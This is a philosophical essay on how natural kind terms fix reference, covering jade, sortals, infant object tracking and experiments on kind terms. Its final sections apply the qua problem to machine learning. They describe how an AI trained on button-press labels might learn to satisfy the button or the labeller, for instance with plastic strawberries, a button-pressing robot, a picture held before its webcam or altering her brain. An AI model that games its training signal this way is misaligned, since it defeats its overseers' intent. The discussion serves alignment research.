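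His main example is the word "gene". He argues that geneticists were always talking about segments of chromosomes, even those who rejected the theory that genes are on chromosomes, because the segments produced the effects they followed in breeding experiments. But classical geneticists divided chromosomes into genes by the segments' effects on visible traits, such as the eye colour of fruit flies, while molecular biologists later divided them by the segments' immediate action in the cell. So two uses of "gene" could refer to different sets of segments.

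This theory needs a way to sort the uses of a term, and many uses are mixed. Suppose Priestley wrote that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air because such air readily absorbs phlogiston. The first half is about a gas he had watched a candle burn in, and the second half depends on his theory. It is hard to see what would make one initiating event the right one for "dephlogisticated air" here. Christina McLeish proposed a "disjunctive" form of partial reference for terms like this. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* objects that her account can't separate the descriptions that fix a term's reference from those that people merely associate with it. If any of a theory's claims might be part of what fixes the reference of its terms, the theory will be true by definition, which nobody thinks about the phlogiston theory.

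Kitcher's short answer to the qua problem is that a word refers to the kind that best fits the speaker's dispositions to apply and withhold it. Someone who names tigers, for example, would refuse to apply her word to many other mammals and carnivores, so it doesn't refer to mammals or carnivores in general. Like Miller's theory, this makes reference depend on how she would go on to sort animals. Sometimes two kinds will fit her dispositions equally well, and then even a single use of the word has no single referent.

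### Jade, whales and the decision to draw a line

Joseph LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), argues that much of what people call discovery about kinds is partly decision. Words for kinds are vague before scientists study those kinds. When scientists find a difference that earlier speakers never considered, they make the word more precise, and they could often have done so in another way without making a mistake.

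LaPorte's biological example is the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish". He thinks that it was neither clearly true nor clearly false as earlier speakers used it, and that zoologists made it true by refining "fish". On the usual view, people once thought that whales were fish, and zoologists discovered that they were wrong. Much of the history supports LaPorte. Aristotle already knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, yet Linnaeus put them among the fishes in 1735 and moved them to the mammals only in 1758. In 1818 a New York jury heard a naturalist testify that whales are not fish, and still decided that whale oil was fish oil under the state's inspection law. The jurors didn't lack facts about whales. But the trial would also make sense if "fish" already had two definite meanings, one for merchants and one for naturalists, in which case there was no vague word to refine.

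LaPorte's other main example is jade. Two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, go by this name. They look alike but differ in chemical composition and structure. On his account, Chinese speakers had for centuries applied their word for jade to nephrite, and when jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century, they came to count it as jade too. They could equally well have said that the new stone was not jade. The case looks like a real-life version of Twin Earth, in which speakers encountered the equivalent of XYZ and applied their existing word to it.

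The first part of this account is sound, since nephrite was the preferred stone in early China, although carvers used others as well, according to *Scientific Examination of Art* (2005). The rest is less certain. The gem laboratory Lotus Gemology reports that the older stone was called *yù* and that jadeite already had its own Chinese name, *fei cui*, when a French chemist classified it. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Chinese Hardstone Carvings* says that jade, by the traditional Chinese definition, is nephrite. Putnam was therefore wrong to write in 1975 that the Chinese did not recognise a difference. If they noticed the difference and gave the new stone its own name, it is doubtful that they simply extended the old word.

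The European word has a different history. The gemmologist Richard Hughes recounts that Alexis Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. After British and French soldiers looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, Damour examined more Chinese jade, found that the intensely green stones were chemically different, and in 1863 named them jadeite. Lotus Gemology adds that Damour had named nephrite from the Greek for kidney because he mistook it for a Central American stone that a Spanish doctor had linked to kidney disease in the sixteenth century. That stone, like jadeite, was a pyroxene. So Europeans had probably been grounding "jade" in both minerals long before anyone could tell them apart.

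The jade case is closer to Field's "mass" than to a Twin Earth case, since the second mineral was among the samples from early on. LaPorte's main point still holds despite this correction. After 1863 Europeans could have restricted "jade" to either mineral, and nothing about their earlier use of the word would have made either choice a mistake. They continued to use it for both, while the traditional Chinese definition covers only one.

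### Letting later theorists decide

Iikawa and Sasaki reject partial reference because of what it implies about Twin Earth. Nobody in the sixteenth century could have distinguished water from XYZ, so "water" would have partially referred to both. Calling a glass of XYZ "water" would then have been neither true nor false, whereas Putnam's example was supposed to show that it was false. They want to keep Putnam's verdict, and they also think the qua problem shows that reference requires a full description of the kind. Sixteenth-century speakers had no such description, so on their view later scientists provide it.

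Iikawa and Sasaki hold a form of *temporal externalism*, on which later events help to determine what earlier words meant. The usual argument for it uses the example of gold and platinum. In the eighteenth century people identified gold partly by its dissolving only in aqua regia (a mixture of two acids), which is also true of platinum. When chemists distinguished platinum, they could have chosen to call both metals "gold". Temporal externalists think that earlier speakers' "gold" would then have referred to both. Many people will say instead that the word's meaning would have changed. Iikawa and Sasaki defend temporal externalism by what it can explain, without relying on this example.

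They adapt a theory by Stathis Psillos, in which the important descriptions are *core causal descriptions*. In effect, these state a kind's super-explanatory property, such as being H₂O in the case of water. Their version has two conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

- **Success:** a term refers to whatever uniquely satisfies the core causal descriptions that the relevant later theory associates with it.
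- **Identity:** an earlier term and a later one refer to the same thing if the earlier speakers and the later theory share some set of descriptions D, and the later theory's core descriptions explain the properties in D. (Two terms can also be linked through a third.)

Lavoisier, for example, wrongly thought that all acids contain oxygen. If his core description had fixed what he meant by "oxygen", the word would have referred to nothing. But modern chemists accept some of his other descriptions, such as how to produce the gas, and their account of oxygen explains why those descriptions are true. On this theory, he was therefore talking about oxygen and was wrong about acids. Past speakers can be badly mistaken about a kind and still refer to it, provided that later theorists agree with them about something.

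Iikawa and Sasaki count a later theory as relevant if its users are disposed to regard their own use of the term and the earlier use as referring to the same thing. Present-day chemists think their word "water" refers to what it referred to on Earth in 1550, but they would not think it refers to the liquid on Twin Earth. However, two later communities could each see themselves as continuing an old practice and still apply the term to different things, as Chinese and European speakers did with jade. The two conditions don't determine which community would be right. If both communities' theories are relevant, the old word seems to have had two referents, which leads back to partial reference.

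There might also be no later theorists. If a catastrophe had ended human life in 1760, no chemist would ever have described water as H₂O, and on this theory it is hard to see how anyone could ever have referred to water. Iikawa and Sasaki complain that their rivals must treat most pre-scientific statements about water as not being about it, but their own theory avoids this only if science continues. Its verdict about Twin Earth is also conditional, since chemists who met XYZ might have decided to count it as water. The later descriptions also contain words such as "hydrogen", whose reference depends on still later theories. This creates a regress like the one facing hybrid theories, except that it runs into the future rather than the past. Iikawa and Sasaki accept that reference to natural kinds is always provisional.

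Reinikainen made two objections to temporal externalism in 2022. One is that it must allow later speakers to be wrong about what earlier speakers meant, not just to decide it. Iikawa and Sasaki reply that later theorists can fail in two ways. Their core descriptions may be false or fit more than one kind, or they may misidentify what earlier people believed. For example, if Lavoisier actually ran a different experiment that could not produce oxygen, chemists who say he referred to oxygen may be mistaken. This reply is fair, but it leaves later theorists free to choose whenever several kinds satisfy both conditions.

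The other objection is that a speaker's mental state and past behaviour are enough to explain what he says, so later theories have nothing to add. Iikawa and Sasaki answer that we need later theories to judge whether he *succeeded* in referring. But even if we need modern chemistry to find out what was in Lavoisier's apparatus, it doesn't follow that modern chemistry made his word refer to it.

### How much structure the world must supply

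A causal theorist may prefer to say that the samples' hidden nature fixed the referent from the beginning. Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argue that the whole Kripke–Putnam account depends on this untenable idea. Its usual form is *micro-essentialism*, the view that all members of a kind necessarily share a microstructure that explains their observable properties. Häggqvist and Wikforss think this view fails even as a placeholder for whatever essence science may find. The most popular alternative treats a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. They accept this alternative only in part, and argue that the part they accept does not save the Kripke–Putnam account. They favour a more sophisticated version of the cluster theory of reference that Kripke rejected.

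Raatikainen agrees that members of a biological species do not all share one microstructure, and that even chemical kinds don't form a single hierarchy independent of anyone's interests. But he thinks the causal theory needs only that kinds can differ in ways nobody can yet detect, and that people can refer to a kind before they have a reliable test for it. On his view, kinds may have vague boundaries or depend on ancestry, and which kinds matter may depend on what people are investigating.

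One of his examples is the African elephant. Zoologists long treated it as a single species, until genetic studies around 2010 led them to conclude that there are two, the bush elephant and the forest elephant, as distinct from each other as the Asian elephant is from the woolly mammoth. The example shows a limit to LaPorte's argument, because although zoologists could choose whether to keep calling both animals "African elephants", they did not choose how many species there were, given what they meant by "species".

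Raatikainen also distinguishes using a description to introduce a word from making it part of the word's meaning, so that every competent speaker must know it. In his view, Häggqvist and Wikforss argue only that namers use descriptions, which Kripke and Putnam never denied. He adds that the extra descriptions they might put in the cluster would not help much, because "is a natural kind" doesn't distinguish water from XYZ, and "people call it 'water'" can't help whoever names it first.

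Raatikainen defends the causal theory of borrowing well, but he concedes a lot about grounding. He allows that introducing a kind term requires some descriptive element, and claims only that people can refer to an unexplained kind within "some tolerable degree of indeterminacy and partial reference". His historical cases support no more than that. From the sixteenth century, miners in parts of central Europe died of what people called "mountain sickness". Doctors identified it as lung cancer in 1879, and later researchers attributed it to radon, a radioactive gas. The miners could clearly talk about the disease before anyone understood it. But it is unclear whether a miner whose lung cancer came from smoking had mountain sickness, because the term might have referred to lung cancer or only to the kind radon causes, and its early users had done nothing to settle which.

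### When there is no single referent to keep

If any of these philosophers is right, there is sometimes no definite referent for referent preservation to preserve. Suppose an agent that learned Newton's physics has the goal of keeping a spacecraft's mass constant. It then adopts relativity theory and decides to keep using "mass" for whatever the word referred to before. Relativity distinguishes proper mass from relativistic mass, but the two are almost equal while the craft is slow, so this causes no difficulty. At 60% of the speed of light, the agent would have to shed a fifth of the craft to keep its relativistic mass constant, but would not have to shed anything to keep its proper mass constant. Even a perfect record of everything the agent had ever weighed would not show which of these the old goal required.

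Reference is unsettled only within limits, since "mass" never partially referred to temperature. The agent can rule out many translations of its goal, and it doesn't have to choose among the remaining candidates when they agree. How it should act when they disagree is a separate question. If Kitcher is right, some apparent conflicts also disappear once the agent knows how the particular use of the word in its goal was grounded, so it would need to have kept that information as well as its samples.

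On LaPorte's view, the agent has to make a choice that the word's old meaning doesn't determine. Temporal externalism is more troubling for anyone who hoped that having to preserve the referent would constrain the agent. An agent that revises its own model and still regards the term as the same one may itself be the relevant later theorist. Whichever of the remaining candidates it chose would then have been the term's referent all along, so it could not fail to preserve the referent by choosing among them.

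## Whether picking something out requires a sortal concept

Most of the theories so far assume that a namer has already picked out a particular thing, and are meant to explain which of its kinds her word refers to. Sortalists think she can't pick the thing out unless she has a concept of what sort of thing it is. If they are right, a purely causal theory of grounding fails before the choice between echidnas and monotremes comes up, because nobody could have the animal in mind without thinking of it under a sortal.

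### The argument from sameness

Newstead, in *Singling Out Objects without Sortals*, sets out a rough version of the sortalists' argument:

1. To refer to an object, a person must know which object it is.
2. To know which object it is, she must know what sortal it falls under.
3. So she can't refer to an object without knowing what sortal it falls under.

Step 2 is the controversial one. Michael Dummett defended it by considering names. He thought that meeting the bearer of a name isn't enough to know what the name stands for. One must also know how to recognise the bearer as the same thing again, which is what a sortal's criterion of identity provides. Dummett took the idea from Frege, who had made a similar point about numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* recounts it, one person might count a deck of cards as one thing and another as fifty-two, so people have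 to know what they are counting before they begin. Picking out a single thing looks like counting to one, so it seems to require the same knowledge.

Peter Geach and David Wiggins both held that questions about sameness need a sortal, but for different reasons. Suppose someone melts down a glass bottle and blows the glass into a jam pot. On Geach's view, the bottle and the pot can be the same piece of glass without being the same bottle, and it makes no sense to ask whether they are simply the same. Wiggins thought this was impossible, because if *a* is *b*, whatever is true of one is true of the other. The piece of glass survived the furnace and the bottle didn't, so the glass and the bottle must have been two things in exactly the same place. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Sameness and Substance Renewed* describes Wiggins as holding that identity isn't relative to a sortal,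 but that whenever *a* is *b*, there is some sortal *f* such that *a* is the same *f* as *b*.

Wiggins's view makes the qua problem worse. Anyone who points at the bottle also points at the piece of glass, and she can't single out one of them by pointing more carefully.

Goodman (2012), in *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, observes that this difficulty depends on the disputed claim that two objects can fill exactly the same space. She distinguishes *metaphysical sortalism*, on which facts about identity depend on facts about kinds, from *thought sortalism*, on which nobody can single out an object without using a sortal for it. People usually accept or reject the two views together, but the argument for thought sortalism doesn't rest entirely on metaphysics. Even if there is only one object where the bottle stands, it has parts, and perception rarely shows exactly where an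 object ends. Someone looking at an apple can't see whether a slice is missing from the far side. They also can't think of the apple as one thing without distinguishing it from others, which seems to require some principle about what counts as one thing.

Wiggins's standard for sortals is high enough to exclude even "animal", because he thinks it doesn't determine a single principle of individuation until the context or a more specific word, such as "cat", supplies one. The hybrid theory of Devitt and Sterelny would therefore not satisfy him, since "animal" is their own example of a category under which a namer might think of Nana. It is hard to say what would satisfy him in general, because he claims that questions of individuation rest in the end on "ultimate" sortals but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, never gives a definite example of one.

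Wiggins is less demanding about what the thinker has to know. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, he holds that she need not be able to say what kind of thing she has singled out, but something about how she deals with it must come close enough to singling it out as a thing of its kind. *Same Again?* (Human 2015) quotes his example of a man who finds a strange object and keeps it in his pocket. The man doesn't know what it is, but he is sure from the stable way it persists that it belongs to *some* definite kind. E. J. Lowe weakened the requirement differently. On the view he called categorialism, a thinker needs only an implicit grasp of the criterion of identity for the object's broad category.

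### A rock in the fog

Suppose a woman walking in fog sees a dark shape on a hillside and thinks, "That animal hasn't moved." The fog lifts, and she sees that it is a rock. Had she been thinking about the rock?

Michael Ayers would say that the woman had picked out the rock. On his view, physical objects are natural units, held together by causes, and they begin and cease to exist whatever concepts anyone applies to them. The woman needed only to notice one. In *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), John Campbell similarly argued that people can consciously attend to a thing before they apply any sortal to it. The visual system selects the thing largely by its location. On both views, the woman had a false belief about the rock.

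She would naturally say afterwards, "It was a rock all along", which supports them because the remark makes sense only if "it" refers to what she had been watching. Goodman adds that two people can see a small white shape in the grass and argue about whether it is a frightened rabbit or a ball of wool. They are disagreeing only if they are thinking about the same thing, and at least one of them has its sort wrong. People can also look at something to find out what it is. The first Europeans to see an echidna presumably did, and they could hardly have wondered what it was if they had needed to know its sort to think about it.

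Sortalists have a good reply when the mistake is small. Someone who takes a dog for a large cat can still be thinking of *that animal*, because she knows that cats are animals and the dog is one. (Wiggins, having excluded "animal", would need a narrower sortal that still covers both, perhaps "mammal".) But no sortal covers both animals and rocks, unless "physical object" is one. Goodman has also heard sortalists suggest that any sortal will do, even a false one. This gives up their main argument, since the sortal was meant to determine which thing the thought is about, and "animal" can't have determined that the woman's thought was about a rock.

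Lowe's view doesn't obviously help her either. An animal can gradually replace its matter and still be the same animal, but a rock does not persist in this way. If animals and rocks therefore belong to different categories, she applied the wrong criterion of identity, and so she seems not to have singled out the rock.

Wiggins's answer depends on how well she was dealing with the object. She was right about where it was and that it would still be there in a minute, but wrong to expect it to run if she clapped her hands. That may be close enough to treating it as the kind of thing it is. Wiggins says her relation to the object must "sufficiently" approximate this, which leaves the case open. He can therefore avoid the counterexample, but only by making his requirement so flexible that it is hard to tell who would fail it.

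The example assumes that the woman could make out the shape's outline. If the fog had hidden where the rock ended and a bush began, she might have been attending to both together, or to no single thing. *Ayers on Relative Identity*, a defence of sortalism, maintains that picking things out non-arbitrarily requires principles and that only sortals supply them. Goodman accepts that there must be principles but disputes that they have to come from a concept in the woman's thought.

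In Newstead's example, Sam picks up a small woven cylinder with a lid in an anthropology museum and names it "Muki". The naming seems to succeed, even though he has no idea that the object is a Japanese eel trap. He does think of it as a kind of basket, however, and Newstead concludes only that he needs no *specific* sortal, leaving open whether he could have named it without any sortal at all.

### What babies expect behind a screen

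Some psychologists have adopted sortalism as a theory of how people keep track of things. In *Does the Identity of an Object Depend on Its Category?*, Leonard and Rips (2019) describe it as the theory that whether Rover is the same dog from one day to the next depends on the meaning of "dog". They argue that recent work in philosophy and psychology raises two worries for it. Babies provide a more direct test because they have few, if any, concepts of kinds. If people need a concept like "ball" or "cup" to follow an object, a baby without such concepts should not be able to follow one.

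Psychologists usually test this by showing babies an event that could end in two ways. A baby who looks longer at one ending probably didn't expect it. The table lists the main experiments that Goodman describes, by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke, Fei Xu, Susan Carey and their colleagues.

| Age | What the babies saw | Which ending they looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | A screen swings through 180° and back. Then a box goes behind it. | The screen swings all the way, as if the box were not there. |
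| 5 months | A tall rabbit passes behind a screen with a gap cut in its upper half. | The rabbit does not appear in the gap. |
| 4 months | A rod comes out from behind one screen and goes back, then an identical rod does the same at another screen. Nothing crosses the space between them. | There is only one rod. |
| 4 months | The same, except that a rod crosses the space. | Neither: they looked equally at one rod and at two. |
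| 10 months | A ball comes out from one side of a single screen and goes back, then a bottle does the same on the other side. | They did not look longer at a single object. |
| 12 months | The same. | There is only one object. |
| 10 and 12 months | The same, after the babies have seen the ball and the bottle together. | There is only one object. |

By five months, babies expect that two objects can't be in the same place at once and that an object can't move from one place to another without passing through the space between. They can use these principles to work out how many objects there are. This counts strongly against the view that following an object requires a concept like "ball".

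Xu and Carey (1996) ran an experiment with a ball and a bottle to find out when babies begin to use differences between kinds. Ten-month-olds apparently didn't infer from the difference between the ball and the bottle that there were two things, but they had no trouble remembering that there were two once they had seen both at the same time.

The four-month-olds who saw a rod cross the space looked equally at one rod and at two, presumably because what they had seen was compatible with either. The ten-month-olds may also have had no expectation about the number of objects, so it doesn't follow that they thought the ball had turned into a bottle. Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon argued in 1998 that a baby who doesn't look longer may have found the task too hard for some other reason. They used a simpler event, in which a box went behind a screen and a ball came out at the other side. Babies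 well under ten months old looked longer when the screen was too narrow to hide both objects. They seem to have used the difference in appearance to tell that there were two.

Wilcox and Baillargeon's results suggest that babies can use such differences before the end of their first year. But they don't show that younger babies use sortals, because a box and a ball also differ in shape, and a baby could respond to this without having a concept of either. Xu later suggested that hearing words for things helps babies as young as nine months to acquire sortals. Quine had gone further and argued that nobody divides the world into objects before learning language. The experiments with four- and five-month-olds are hard to reconcile with this, and experiments with other primates also count against it.

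### Whether "physical object" is a sortal

Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argued that young babies have at least one sortal, *physical object*, which would reconcile sortalism with the infant evidence. Xu defended the same view in *From Lot's wife to a pillar of salt* (1997). She defined a physical object as anything bounded, coherent and three-dimensional that moves as a whole, and thought that *physical object* might be the first sortal a baby has. If she is right, the woman in the fog could have been thinking of *that physical object*, and the rock fits this description.

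According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Substance*, Wiggins thinks concepts such as "material thing" are too general to individuate anything until something more specific completes them. Ayers agrees with Xu that the concept of a physical object lets people count things and follow them through time, but he denies that it is a sortal because it doesn't say what an object essentially is. To this extent, he and Xu disagree about how to use the word "sortal".

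Xu and Ayers also disagree about Lot's wife, who in the Bible turns into a pillar of salt. Xu thinks the physical object could survive the change, and Ayers would deny it. This affects naming, because on Xu's view a name someone gave to *that physical object* might still have a bearer after the woman had ceased to exist.

If babies have the concept, it is narrower than it sounds. Rips and Hespos (2015) report that babies can keep track of up to three solid objects after these go out of sight, but not piles of sand, which don't stay together when they move. So the babies' principles don't apply to everything they see, and this restriction is part of what one would expect of a sortal.

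The principles can also pick out something an adult would not. In an experiment by Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), ten-month-olds saw a toy duck and a toy truck, one resting on the other. They treated the stack as one thing and expected it to move together. Older children were surprised when someone lifted the stack and the toys stayed together. If a ten-month-old could name what she saw, her word would presumably refer to the whole stack. For the duck to be a separate candidate, she would need either to have a concept of ducks or to see the duck move on its own.

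Goodman doubts that babies need any concept to pick out an object. Their looking times show that they are sensitive to how objects behave, but this sensitivity could belong to their visual system. She thinks sortalists commit a "descriptivist fallacy" when they assume that a principle for individuating objects can guide someone's thinking only through a concept. A baby's visual system can treat parts that move together as one thing even if none of the baby's thoughts contain the concept *physical object*.

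Looking times alone can't easily decide between Goodman and Xu, because both would expect a baby to look at the same things. To show that babies have the concept, psychologists would need evidence that babies use it in other thoughts, such as conclusions about objects they are not watching. The difference matters to hybrid theories, because a rule built into the visual system would not add to their regress of descriptions.

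### Tracking several things at once

Adults have many sortals, but experiments on *multiple-object tracking* suggest that they don't rely on them to follow things. In the standard task, which Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm introduced in 1988, a person sees about ten identical shapes on a screen. A few flash, and then all of them move unpredictably. When the shapes stop, she has to say which ones flashed. Most people can track about four.

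A viewer can't use the concept "disc" to pick out the discs she is following, because it applies equally to the others. A sortalist may reply that she is following each one as *the same disc*, and that a sortal makes this possible. The difficulty of tracking parts is better evidence against the sortalist. Goodman reports that adults track whole objects much better than parts, and that they keep tracking an object while something hides it. People have concepts of parts, such as "the end of a stick", that are clear enough for them to judge what counts as the same end. If concepts guided tracking, the ends of sticks should not be so much harder to follow than sticks.

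Devitt's later theory left it unclear why the namer's perception should focus on the whole cat, Nana, when only her head was visible. Goodman answers that human perception tracks whole objects by default. The principles involved are much more general than "animal", since they also apply to rocks and bottles. People can still name a part, such as the arm of a statue, but they need some further resource to override the default, and Goodman leaves open whether that resource is a concept.

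Tracking may also explain why "Nana" doesn't name a time-slice of the cat, which Reinikainen's causal theory could not do. The visual system predicts that something that goes behind a screen will come out on the other side, and a time-slice can't do that. The cat produces no pattern on the retina while it is behind the screen, so a retinal pattern is a poor candidate for what the namer is tracking.

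But tracking is much less useful when someone stops watching. Newstead imagines a grey cat that disappears under a car and a black cat that emerges where the grey one would have come out. A perceiver who used only motion might take them for the same animal. Newstead concludes that people need ordinary sortals to re-identify things after a gap. This seems right, but "cat" isn't enough, since both animals are cats. It helps to know that cats, unlike octopuses, don't change colour in a minute. Someone who knows what sort of thing she saw can use facts like this to judge whether she is seeing it again.

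### How people use words for kinds

Someone can follow an echidna all afternoon without settling whether her word for it also applies to a platypus. The experiments on tracking concern individuals. Other experiments test what people rely on when they apply words for kinds, and whether they would keep using a word for its original samples if the description associated with the word turned out to be false.

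Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton (1996) based their experiments on Putnam's Twin Earth. They asked people to judge sentences about "cat" and other familiar words in imaginary cases. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* reports that 58% of the responses in one experiment and 76% in another fitted the causal-historical theory. Some people contradicted themselves. They agreed both that Tibby was a cat, though everyone had been wrong to think her a mammal, and that she was not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars. Braisby and his colleagues concluded that people were switching between two meanings of "cat".

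Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon (2016) also argued that kind terms are ambiguous, each having a descriptive meaning and a causal-historical one. They found that context affected whether people went by a word's description or its causal history, and that some people again seemed to contradict themselves. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe (2020) found a similar effect of context. People gave more weight to superficial properties when asked in a legal setting and to hidden structure when asked in a scientific one.

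Michael Devitt and Brian Porter (2021) suspected that the methods were at fault. Some experiments had asked people what a word refers to, which ordinary speakers may be bad at judging. Others had asked whether a sentence was true, which suggests a way of using the word. Devitt and Porter instead got people to write their own sentences after reading a story. The story said that medieval biologists had described an animal called the "catoblepas", with a head too heavy to lift, scales on its back and poisonous breath. Historians then discovered that the biologists had been observing wildebeest and had misunderstood what they saw. (In an earlier version, participants had tended to take the catoblepas for a myth, and a few seemed to think that wildebeest do not exist, so Devitt and Porter rewrote it.)

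The competing theories make different predictions about this story:

| Theory | Prediction about "catoblepas" | Evidence against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Description theory | There were never any catoblepas, because nothing fits the description. | Many people go by the samples or their hidden nature. |
| Causal-historical theory | Catoblepas are wildebeest. | Many people go by the description, even when they write their own sentences. |
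| Ambiguity theory | Either answer can be right, depending on which meaning the speaker intends. | Only 17% of people chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when an earlier experiment offered it. |
| Hybrid theory with a single meaning | There may be no definite answer, because the description and the samples point to different things. | People's answers shift with the context. |

Devitt and Porter had hoped to vindicate the causal-historical theory. Their participants' usage showed both descriptive and causal-historical elements, and further experiments with true-or-false questions did not change this. They concluded that no single theory fits all natural kind terms. Some terms are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some hybrid.

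Devitt and Porter also concluded that experiments like theirs are faulty, because participants had contradicted one another and themselves and so seemed not to be competent with the word. Nobody becomes a competent user of "catoblepas" by reading one paragraph, and the stories used to test familiar words tend to be fantastical. This conclusion weakens the first, however. If participants hadn't mastered "catoblepas", their sentences are poor evidence about how "tiger" refers. The eclectic view may still be true, but it needs evidence from words people already use and mistakes they could really have made.

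Other evidence also points to more than one factor. James Genone and Tania Lombrozo (2012) found that most people used both descriptive and causal information to judge what a word referred to. Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä (2021) used Twin Earth cases and found that both deep structure and appearance affected how people classified new samples. Participants' judgments also came in degrees, depending on how similar a sample was to familiar ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Putnam's view that hidden structure determines whether a sample belongs to a kind, or with the view that appearance does.

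The catoblepas story is less useful for testing whether a namer needs the right sortal. The biologists correctly thought they were naming a kind of animal, and Devitt and Sterelny's hybrid theory allows for their mistakes about its breath and scales. Tibby is a better test, because "animal" is false of a robot, and people's judgments about her conflicted. The choice between "catoblepas are wildebeest" and "there are no catoblepas" also doesn't help with nested kinds. Wildebeest are antelopes too, and both answers leave open why the word would refer to wildebeest rather than to antelopes in general.

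### Three things a sortal might be

The dispute about sortals is partly about whether a sortal is a description the thinker holds, a procedure for tracking things, or a fact about the thing itself.

The evidence suggests that people can pick out an individual without a description of it. Babies follow objects before they are likely to have suitable descriptions, and an adult can follow something while being wrong about what sort of thing it is. Still, people do use descriptions when they have them. Goodman suggests that someone who didn't know how rabbits move might lose sight of one in long grass. Descriptions also seem to affect how people apply at least some words for kinds, although the experiments don't show that these descriptions have to include a true sortal.

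A tracking procedure has much better support. Babies' expectations and adults' difficulty with parts suggest that human perception comes with principles about what counts as one thing and when it is the same one again. Even newly hatched chicks may have something similar, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Such a procedure is still a kind of information about sorts, because it favours solid, bounded things and doesn't track piles of sand. A creature with a different procedure could be in contact with the same duck and truck but pick out something else. Ayers and Campbell are therefore right that people can single things out without classifying them, but this doesn't mean causal contact is enough by itself.

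If a sortal is a fact about the thing referred to, measuring how long babies look at things can neither confirm nor refute the claim that reference requires one. A sortalist could accept all the evidence about babies and still insist that the objects they follow belong to kinds. Newstead points out that Frege thought an object must *have* a criterion of identity if questions about its identity are to have answers, but didn't require everyone to be able to state it. *Reference without identity* (2025) presents two arguments that nobody can refer to something that is not an individual.

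But such facts can't select a referent when several candidates have them. Suppose someone names a bronze statue in her garden. If Wiggins is right, the statue and the bronze are different objects, and each has its own criterion of identity whether or not she knows it. Her visual system would track both in the same way until somebody melted the statue down. Ayers can say that there was only one object, so her word had no rival candidate of this sort. If there were two, something about her other than this tracking must determine which one she named, and a description such as "statue" would do so.

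## What training examples fix in machine-learned concepts

Someone who names a statue and not its bronze can rely on concepts she already has. A machine-learning system may start with no concepts, and then it has only its training examples, their labels, and the generalizations its design favors. The qua problem is therefore a practical one for engineers, because a system that acts on its concept may act on the wrong candidate referent. Systems trained on human text might also borrow reference from the words in that text, which already refer to things.

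### From the farm to the button

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI alignment, devised an example in which the candidates are links in one causal chain. Engineers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what they mean, a man sets various objects on the pedestal, and a woman presses a button whenever she sees something there that looks like a strawberry. Her button presses are the positive labels. A typical one comes about like this:

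farm → strawberry → the man carries it over → strawberry on the pedestal → the woman sees it → she judges that it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The engineers want a concept of strawberries on the pedestal, but the AI could form a concept of almost any link.

| Link | Concept the AI could form | What would satisfy it without a strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| The farm | something from a strawberry farm | a leaf from the farm |
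| The man's carrying | something the man put there | any object he brought (the labels rule this concept out, because he also brought things that were not strawberries) |
| The strawberry on the pedestal | a strawberry on the pedestal | nothing |
| The woman's perception | something that looks to her like a strawberry | a good plastic copy |
| Her judgement | anything that makes her think a strawberry is there | the plastic copy, or a change to her brain |
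| The button press | anything that presses the button | a small robot that runs over and presses it |

Later links in the causal chain can fit the labels better than the strawberry does, because the woman makes mistakes. In Yudkowsky's story, she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Suppose that in 1,000 examples she mislabels 5 by accident and mistakes plastic strawberries for real ones in another 20. A concept of strawberries then gets 25 labels wrong, a concept of what she judges to be a strawberry gets 5 wrong, and a concept of the button being pressed gets none wrong. The later concepts don't fit any of the other labels worse, because a strawberry affects the label only through the woman and the button. Usher's theory had the same problem with retinal patterns.

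More examples can make an AI more likely to learn how the woman judges fruit instead of what a strawberry is. Many learning methods weigh fit against simplicity, for example by choosing the concept with the smallest total when the length of its definition is added to the length of the list of labels it gets wrong. Specifying which 25 of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 165 bits. A description of how the woman judges fruit might well be longer than that, and then the AI would do better to learn "strawberry" and list the exceptions. With a million examples and the same error rate, the list takes about 169,000 bits, so a description of the woman that removed most of it could easily make the total smaller. An AI that already had a model of her for other purposes would only need to refer to it. Yudkowsky likewise expects the problem to appear once an AI is capable enough to understand the people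 who label its examples, so a weaker version might pass every test.

The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it presses the button itself to see whether that counts, it gets a positive label. A third person who corrects the woman's mistakes would become another link in the chain that produces the labels. Appealing to function doesn't obviously help, since training rewarded the AI for predicting button presses. If its function is to find strawberries, that is because the engineers intended it to be.

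Arbital's article *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that an AI that sees through a webcam might learn a concept of a certain pattern of pixels rather than of the object that produces it. The AI could then achieve its goal by putting a picture in front of the webcam. The article suggests building a learner that can fool its own senses and checking whether it still pursues the real object.

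Yudkowsky considers several remedies. The AI could stick to the labelled cases, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. The candidates agree on such cases, so the AI wouldn't have to choose between them. It could also ask people in words which concept they meant. Or its designers could forbid it to use its model of the woman when it defines "strawberry". Yudkowsky worries that a complicated enough description of the fruit might contain a hidden model of her anyway, although he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. All these remedies use something other than the labels to select the referent.

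### A coin at the end of every level

Experimenters have produced a simpler version of the problem in the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Every successful run reaches both the coin and the end of the level, so the reward fits either goal equally well.

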